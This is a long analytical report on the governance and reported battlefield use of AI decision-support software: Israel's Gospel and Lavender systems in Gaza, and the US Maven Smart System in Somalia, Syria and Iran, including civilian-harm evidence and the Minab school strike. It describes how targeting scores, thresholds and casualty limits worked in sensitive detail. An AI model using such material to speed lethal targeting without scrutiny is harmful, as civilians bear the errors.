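States have a second process for military AI in general, which is broad enough to cover both target lists and logistics software. In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on its opportunities and challenges. The resolution creates no new legal duties for states. Its request for views does not single out decision support, but the replies could, and the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* has a section on it.

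A follow-up, resolution 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to outside organizations as well as states. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for that meeting, focuses on AI that supports decisions to use force. At the exchanges, participants could discuss such systems but not make rules for them.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) take place outside the UN. The first was in The Hague in 2023, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". The summits cover military AI as a whole, so decision support is within their scope. Their outcome documents are political commitments and are not legally binding.

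The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, contains measures that apply to "military AI capabilities" in general and do not name decision support. One measure closely fits advisory software. It says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. States that endorse the declaration promise to follow this measure, but the promise is not legally binding.

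Human Rights Watch criticizes both the summits and the declaration for abstract language about "responsibility", which it thinks could obscure states' existing duties. This worry is fair, because an army can call its use of a target list responsible without disclosing how often the list is wrong.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, made the most recent commitment. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China's account contained only the broader phrase that AI should remain "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's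 *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Bessent's version appears to cover decision support more directly than the UN definition, because it concerns decisions rather than weapons. But it would change very little, as would a human-in-the-loop rule, because commanders already approve the lists. Without a text, nobody can say whether the two leaders meant anything stricter.

### What the two kinds of system have in common

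Whether these tracks should stay separate depends partly on how similar the technologies are. Blanchard and Bruun compared the technologies in 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

They found that AI-based versions of both have the same technical weaknesses. The software is opaque and open to tampering, it may lack good data from a war zone, and it can fail in places unlike the one its makers designed it for. Bias can also make errors more common for some groups of people than others.

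Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need different safeguards, because only the weapon can act on its mistakes without a human decision. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore limit the types of target, the area and the duration of a mission, or give a supervisor a way to stop the weapon. For decision support, it matters most whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. Blanchard and Bruun add that an interface can mislead its users by design, so a wrong decision is not always the user's error.

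Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas advisory software can shape target lists beforehand and damage reports afterward. The legal concern about autonomous weapons is that users cannot foresee or control what the weapons will do, while the concern about advisory software is that users will rely on it too much in legal assessments and approve its recommendations passively. Blanchard and Bruun also note that advisory software raises questions under human rights law, which the talks on autonomous weapons have explored less.

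They say states could include decision support in the existing work on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach to it. They think the evidence could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional willingness. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, apply lessons from the autonomous weapons talks about human oversight and accountability, and commission research on the problems specific to decision support.

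This advice is cautious, but their own comparison gives some reason to prefer separate rules. The weapons text's provisions on testing, training and automation bias could apply to advisory software almost unchanged. But limits on how long a weapon may search for targets, or a requirement that operators can deactivate it in time, would do little about a wrong address in a target folder.

### Whether to widen the weapons talks

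The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both worry about advisory software, but neither asks the weapons talks to cover all of it. ICRC guidance lists autonomous weapons and decision support as separate concerns, and the organization wants different measures for each. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC opposed any narrowing of the draft definition. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

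For decision support, the ICRC instead calls in its submission to the secretary-general for legal reviews of systems that affect how forces use weapons, and for humans to make the legal judgments themselves. The ICRC accepts that well-designed software can help spare civilians, for instance by recognizing where they are and warning the force. It also says that any new measures may take different forms depending on how the AI is used.

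Simply widening the definition of autonomous weapons to include advisory software would be awkward, as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people shows. The ban would stop an autonomous weapon from targeting people, but if it also covered advisory software, it could forbid a program that helps an analyst confirm that a man is an enemy commander and not the commander's neighbor.

Human Rights Watch goes much further on decision support, but keeps it separate from the treaty it wants on autonomous weapons. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states ensure, among other things, that people using these systems have meaningful control and can keep up with their speed and scale. The phrase "as the basis" leaves the moratorium's scope partly unclear. It plainly covers a commander who bombs whatever a program lists, but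 it may not cover a detector that supplies one of six pieces of evidence.

In Geneva, states mainly disagreed about how broadly to define autonomous weapons and whether to have a treaty at all. Germany said the definition should be broader rather than too narrow, and Ireland and Bangladesh wanted to tighten the exclusion for targets that people had chosen. Greece and Israel supported adding the words "lethal force", which others feared would leave out some weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide how humans control them. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but said the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument.

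The best argument for widening the talks is that an army can easily satisfy a rule that covers only weapons by adding a token human. An army whose drones pick their own targets could have an officer at a console click on each target and argue that a person determined every one, but civilians would face much the same danger. Advisory systems are also in use now, and the second track has produced nothing that could compel an army to test them. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her complaint about the November outcome.

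Supporters of narrow talks can reply that a broader subject would make agreement even less likely. States could not agree in November to negotiate about weapons that act without human intervention, which many governments already want to restrict. Armies use decision support every day, often for purposes nobody objects to, so including it would give more states a reason to use their veto. It would also bring back the problem of the weather station, since almost any military computer can contribute something to an attack.

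Those who want to keep advisory systems out of the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have the better argument, at least while one state can block those talks over a single word. Their argument is weaker against a separate process for decision-support systems. That process would not have to define all such systems as weapons, and states could start it in a forum where no single government has a veto.

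## Reported AI target generation in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, is probably the most closely reported case of an army using advisory software to produce targets in bulk. Journalists have described three programs. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings and other sites to attack, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a tracked person arrives home.

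Most of the public evidence about how officers used these programs comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, as The Washington Post notes. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Four months later, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) cited six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. The magazine shared these accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not separate confirmation.

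Two American newspapers provided a better check in December 2024. Kingsley (2024) and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. More than 25 of them had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

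### Inputs, outputs and approvals

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) openly promoted the Gospel. On November 2, 2023, its spokesperson said the IDF used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

The Gospel runs on hundreds of predictive algorithms, according to The Washington Post. They search intercepted communications, satellite pictures and social networks, and give the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. Engineers trained one algorithm to find a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, which cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst checks each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", a stock of targets ready for attack. +972 Magazine's sources said the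 Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected low-ranking militants, and that the person checking a target did not need to spend long on it.

The Gospel's share of the bombing is unclear. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. According to The Washington Post, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to adding one photograph to its file.

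Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, according to Abraham's sources. Its developers supplied data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, and the software looks for people who resemble them. Three people described a similar score to The Washington Post. They said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise it.

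The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabeled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a paper he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. Such software learns from a few confirmed militants and many people whose status is unconfirmed. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so the score measures how closely a person resembles known militants. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

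Accounts differ on how people checked Lavender's output. Abraham's sources say the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. Before bombing a suspected junior militant's home, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man and check the expected civilian deaths. The Washington Post reports that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Kingsley found that practice varied by unit. Some officers wanted to overhear a man discussing his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said a listing in Lavender was enough in other units.

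In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

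The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the commander of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham, who obtained footage and slides. The commander also stressed that people make the final decisions. The IDF may regard the scoring software as separate from the database, which could make its statement about the database literally true, but officers would still have used both to find people to attack.

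There is less evidence for "Where's Daddy?". Abraham's sources describe it as one of several programs that take names from target lists, link each person to a family home, and alert an officer when the person arrives there. The officer then marks the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Kingsley describes a similar technique without using the name. When a phone seemed to be near its owner's home address, software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to check whether they had found a wanted militant. In Kingsley's account the match leads to more intelligence work, whereas in Abraham's it can lead straight to a strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but did not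 mention tracking software.

### The reported figures

The most quoted figure, 37,000, is the number of people Lavender flagged "at its peak", according to B., a senior officer who used it. Four of Abraham's six sources gave roughly this number. It is not the number of people whom officers approved for attack or whom Israel killed. B. added that the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. +972 had earlier reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Lavender's figure may be higher partly because it included members of Islamic Jihad, civilians who fit the looser definitions, or both. The IDF denied that a kill list existed.

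The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone. He said he spent that long on each target to check that the person was male, often by listening to a voice, and did this dozens of times a day. It was one step in the process, since officers still had to consider expected civilian deaths. The Washington Post reports that vetting recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. That range does not refute B., because the newspaper also heard that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. But 20 seconds is one officer's account of his own work, and people often quote it as though it were the army's average. (Whether any such check can counter automation bias is a separate question.)

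The figures for permitted civilian deaths have the strongest support because reporters from several organizations found similar numbers and The New York Times checked military orders with officers who knew their content.

| Period | Civilians whom officers could put at risk in one strike | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | One, for a high-level target | A former IDF legal adviser, in The Washington Post |
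| Earlier conflicts with Hamas | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Kingsley |
| From 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023 | Up to 20, on a mid-ranking officer's authority, even for the lowest-ranking fighters | Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | Up to 15 or 20 for a suspected junior militant, with a temporary drop to five | Abraham |
| From November 5, 2023 | More than ten only with special permission, for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Kingsley |

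Both Abraham and Kingsley report that commanders sometimes approved strikes on senior Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. A separate order on October 8 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military removed that limit two days later.

The IDF told the Guardian that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. In a later statement to The New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7 but said its methods were lawful. Officers could apply a fixed limit and still assess each target individually if they treated the limit only as a maximum. Abraham's sources say they made no individual assessment for junior targets.

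### What the accuracy check could show

The error rate of about 10 percent comes from a check that intelligence staff reportedly did before the army approved wide use of Lavender. They examined a random sample of several hundred people whom the software had selected and judged that it had correctly identified about 90 percent of them. The figure is an estimate of precision, the share of flagged people who belonged on the list. Neither Kingsley nor The Washington Post gives an error rate for Lavender, so the number depends on Abraham's sources.

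If the sample was random and contained, say, 400 names, the true figure for that list was probably within about three percentage points of 90 percent. So the sample was large enough to estimate the figure at that moment, provided the people checking the names knew the right answers.

This last condition is doubtful. Abraham writes that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct results.

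The sample also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose the original threshold flagged 10,000 people, 9,000 of them correctly. Lowering it adds 10,000 more people, who resemble known militants less closely, and only 6,000 of them are militants. The list is now 75 percent correct, but an officer who remembers the original check may still believe it is 90 percent correct.

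According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home. A check of sampled names could confirm that a phone's registered owner was a militant, but not who was carrying the phone on the night of an attack. It also could not show whether the right man was still at home, how many children were with him, or whether attacking him there was lawful.

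A commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point infers from the 10 percent figure that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, but this assumes that the error rate stayed the same when the list was at its longest. The result is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked.

### What reporting in 2025 and 2026 added

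In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database of named militants. It listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health authorities had counted some 53,000 deaths. Named militants made up about 17 percent of that total. The IDF told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect. The true share of fighters could be higher, because Israel would not have known the name or fate of every fighter, but the gap between the two counts is large. The database does not show which deaths resulted from AI recommendations.

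The next month, Microsoft disclosed that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of a Guardian report on the mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls. This supports the claim that Israeli intelligence collected data on a vast scale, but does not show how accurate Lavender was.

The largest new body of testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its title is the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender report, made it with Rachel Szor, so the film adds witnesses but is not an independent check on his earlier work. In *'NAZA'*,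 Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act", which emphasizes commanders' decisions more than faulty software.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further, arguing that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing, and that AI gave them enough targets to carry it out and made each strike look legally defensible. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

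The two American investigations support part of his argument. The air force used up much of its existing target bank within days, and AI helped refill it. But his claim that killing on this scale was impossible without AI goes beyond the evidence. In the first five days, half the targets were what the army called "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said strikes on them were meant to put pressure on civilians. An army willing to bomb for that reason had other ways to find targets.

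Later accounts seem to agree partly because they share sources. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law, but Rehak says their knowledge of its data comes from journalistic investigations. RUSI's 2024 commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued that nobody could fully check the reported claims unless the IDF opened its systems to inspection. The reported error rate still can't be fully checked without that access. Reporters at different organizations used their own sources to confirm that the score existed, that checking was uneven and that the limits on civilian deaths were high, so those claims are better established.

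### Three causes of civilian deaths

The civilian deaths in these accounts had at least three causes: errors in the software, the threshold for flagging people, and the army's rules on how many civilians a strike could kill. Any one of these could have caused civilian deaths without the other two, though people often blame "the AI" for all the deaths.

The software's errors include flagging a man who shared a militant's name or used the militant's old phone. The programs that estimated how many civilians were in a building also made errors. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 16 people had lived in a house and 80 percent of the sector's residents had left, the estimate would be 3.2 people.

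Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in one house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. When Israel struck it on November 16, 2023, 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 of them died, according to two surviving brothers. The neighborhood was largely empty, so the model would have predicted only a handful of people in the house. The IDF said it was attacking a tunnel, so this strike could have gone wrong even if Lavender had never made a mistake. When the estimate is too low, officers can comply on paper with a limit of 20 civilian deaths and still kill twice as many.

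Officers chose the threshold, and when they lowered it, the software returned people with weaker links to Hamas, as asked. B. described constant pressure from superiors to "bring us more targets", and said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defense workers. Better software could have ranked these people more accurately, but officers would still have decided how far down the ranking to go.

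Under the army's rules on civilian deaths, strikes would have killed many civilians even if the target list had been perfect. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 strikes on homes each kill one man flagged as a junior militant and ten civilians who live with him. If the software wrongly flagged ten of the men, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Without those errors, the army would not have made ten of the strikes, and 110 fewer civilians would have died. The other 900 would still have died, because the army had identified those targets correctly and accepted the deaths of the people around them. A rule against bombing junior militants at home with their families would have prevented all 1,010 civilian deaths.

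These numbers are invented, and in Gaza the three causes made one another worse. A limit of 20 civilians per junior militant is far more dangerous when software can list thousands of junior militants as targets. But the timing suggests that the limit did not result from Lavender, because the military issued it within hours of the October 7 attack, about two weeks before it reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. One of Abraham's sources said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only at the very start of the war, for no more than about two weeks. That account fits poorly with the reported date of the permission to adopt the lists, so it is unclear how long officers relied on Lavender so heavily.

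### What a rule on autonomous weapons would have changed

Directive 3000.09 does not bind Israel, and the definition that states agreed on in Geneva in 2026 is not law. Similar rules would probably have changed very little if they had bound the IDF in 2023, because in the reported cases an officer approved a person or a house as a target and an aircrew or another unit carried out the attack. Even B.'s 20-second check would have counted as a human selecting a specific target.

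On the broad reading of "weapon system", the directive's testing duties might have reached Lavender. Realistic tests would have had to include people who swap phones and flee their homes, and the duty to retest after changes might have covered the threshold, which officers reportedly lowered when they ran short of targets. But there is an awkward exception. Abraham's sources say the army used unguided bombs against junior militants, and the directive excludes unguided munitions. (The IDF says that a clear majority of the munitions it used in strikes were precision-guided.)

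The rules on autonomous weapons would apply if the army connected a home-tracking alert to an armed drone with no officer in between. They would then cover the same errors that occurred when alerts went to an officer first.

None of these rules sets its own limit on civilian deaths. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But if the commander's orders permit 20 civilian deaths, and a bomb hits the right house and kills a militant and 20 of his neighbors, only the law of war could make the engagement unintended. Its proportionality rule applies whether a person or a program identified the house. Israeli commanders tightened the limit on November 5, 2023 by giving their officers an order, which required no change to the software.

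## The Maven Smart System, from Somalia to Iran

The Pentagon is more open than Israel about its targeting software. It demonstrates the software publicly and advertises how many targets the software has helped strike, but it rarely discloses which strikes those were. Researchers therefore have counts of civilian deaths in Somalia but no list of AI-assisted strikes to compare them with. Officials have described the worst known error in Iran, the bombing of a school in Minab, in some detail, but have given different answers about whether AI contributed to it.

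### From drone video to strike orders

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with the drone video that its analysts could not keep up with. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of pictures from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Maven's engineers trained computer-vision models to find objects such as vehicles in such video and images. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which sells software for combining data, took its place.

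People now use the name "Maven" for two things. Project Maven is the whole program, including the detection models. The Maven Smart System is a platform, built mainly by Palantir, that puts the models' detections on a map alongside data from many other sources. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because "Maven identified the target" might mean that a model drew a box around a truck, or only that the map displayed a target somebody had entered years earlier.

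In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of the platform. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

On the platform, yellow boxes mark possible targets in live drone or satellite pictures. A user can check the label, choose the target and compare, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or other units that could attack it. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next.

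Maven can pass orders to firing units, so it does more than the advisory software in the repair-yard example. It resembles the example where an officer clicks on a listed target and a drone flies off to attack it, except that Maven can send the order to a unit with a human crew. Maven is therefore probably outside Directive 3000.09 if "weapon system" is read narrowly, and part of a semi-autonomous weapon system if it is read broadly.

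Large language models are a more recent addition. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to classified networks, and Claude has since provided the platform's language functions. Users can ask questions in ordinary English and have the model go through documents or look for patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the military, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Much of what outsiders know about the program's early years comes from Manson's book *Project Maven*.

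CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSIS's evidence is about speed and the number of staff, so it supports only the claim that decisions are faster.

### Ukraine, the 20-person cell and 100,000 users

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a "basic" version of Maven to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps said the war "became our laboratory". The results were mixed. Snow, thick foliage and decoys interfered with detection, and Air Force Times reports that human analysts identified objects correctly more often than Maven.

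The most quoted evidence for the platform also comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. An assessment of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises compared 20 people using Maven with the 2,000 who did similar work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS dates the exercises to 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022. The 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets, is reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

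Matching it with so few people is impressive, even if the true ratio is less extreme. But the smaller number leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the people who label its training images. An exercise also has no real strike site where someone can search the rubble and find out who was there.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, including some in NATO countries. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number of American personnel using it had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September 22 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed much of the growth to the war with Iran. Most of these people probably don't choose targets, since personnel also use Maven to track friendly forces and do general command work.

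In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The Somalia study

US forces used Maven in war well before Ukraine. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's reporting, writes that they introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia they used it at Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces. The models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

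That start date allowed Shabibi to compare the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after it, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007. The Intercept and Airwars published the results on November 18, 2026. The table uses the figures as reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and adds a row for deaths per strike, calculated from the two rows above it.

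| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the average death toll per strike before Maven, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death toll per strike for the other 19.

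The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weak. About nine of the 64 strikes in the earlier period were harmful, or one in seven, and four more would have raised the rate to one in five.

Several other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed per strike.

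The timing suggests that the increase began before Maven arrived. U.S. Africa Command counted 35 airstrikes in Somalia in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Airwars' totals are higher because they include strikes the military has not acknowledged, but 35 is more than half of the 64 strikes Airwars counted in its two-year "before" period. Some of that period came after the new rules, so it is not a clean baseline.

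The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. It includes only incidents that the US military confirmed or that Airwars graded "fair", which according to The Intercept (2020) means they had at least two credible sources. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for just four years, which is more than Airwars' minimum for the whole period. Either the study included some weaker reports or Airwars has revised its data. The US military has confirmed five civilian deaths for the whole campaign, far too few to show any trend.

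According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but did not address the Somalia figures.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase, and writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions is "nigh impossible". Maven could have raised the death toll even if every detection was correct, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, and the looser rules allowed commanders to attack more of them. It could also have made each strike somewhat safer while the new rules made strikes more dangerous overall. The figures fit both accounts, but they count against confident claims that this technology has already spared civilians, since nothing in the Somalia data suggests it has.

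### Tracing AI in a single strike

A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the data, and it may not have them.

On the night of February 2, 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The military accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

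When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The military has admitted killing al-Rawi, but the claim that AI played a part in his death is still an inference from Moore's general remark.

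In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book revealed this episode, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) connects it with a man named Barakat. He had told NPR that helicopters hit the vehicle in which two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

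If Shabibi has matched the two accounts correctly, the model made no error, because the vehicle it detected was there. A person decided that the vehicle was a threat, perhaps partly because software had drawn attention to it during a raid.

### The first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, fewer than the 430 a day the IDF reported for the first weeks in Gaza, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

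The first day of a planned war draws on a list of targets that already exists, so Maven did not find 1,000 targets in a day. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Software can speed up ranking the targets, assigning weapons and sending out orders. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials described Maven's role in roughly this way, saying the Pentagon relied on it to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

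Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder writes that the model, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former naval intelligence officer says that Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets in satellite and other data, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

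The narrower description is more plausible, because it fits what both kinds of software do, and because the military had prepared so many targets beforehand. Still, a model that helps set priorities can affect which buildings are hit on the first morning, when people are most likely to be in them. (Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.)

### The school in Minab

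At about 10:45 that morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A later Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead.

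The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion in March, and satellite images and videos that The New York Times assembled support it. They show that a precision strike hit the school at around the same time as attacks on the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. As of late September, however, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump had blamed Iran.

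The school was on a target list because American intelligence had recorded the site, once part of the naval base, as military. Gizmodo, citing The New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency labeled it a target and passed the label to Central Command. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field, according to a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The label therefore stayed in place for about seven years after someone in the government had evidence that it was wrong.

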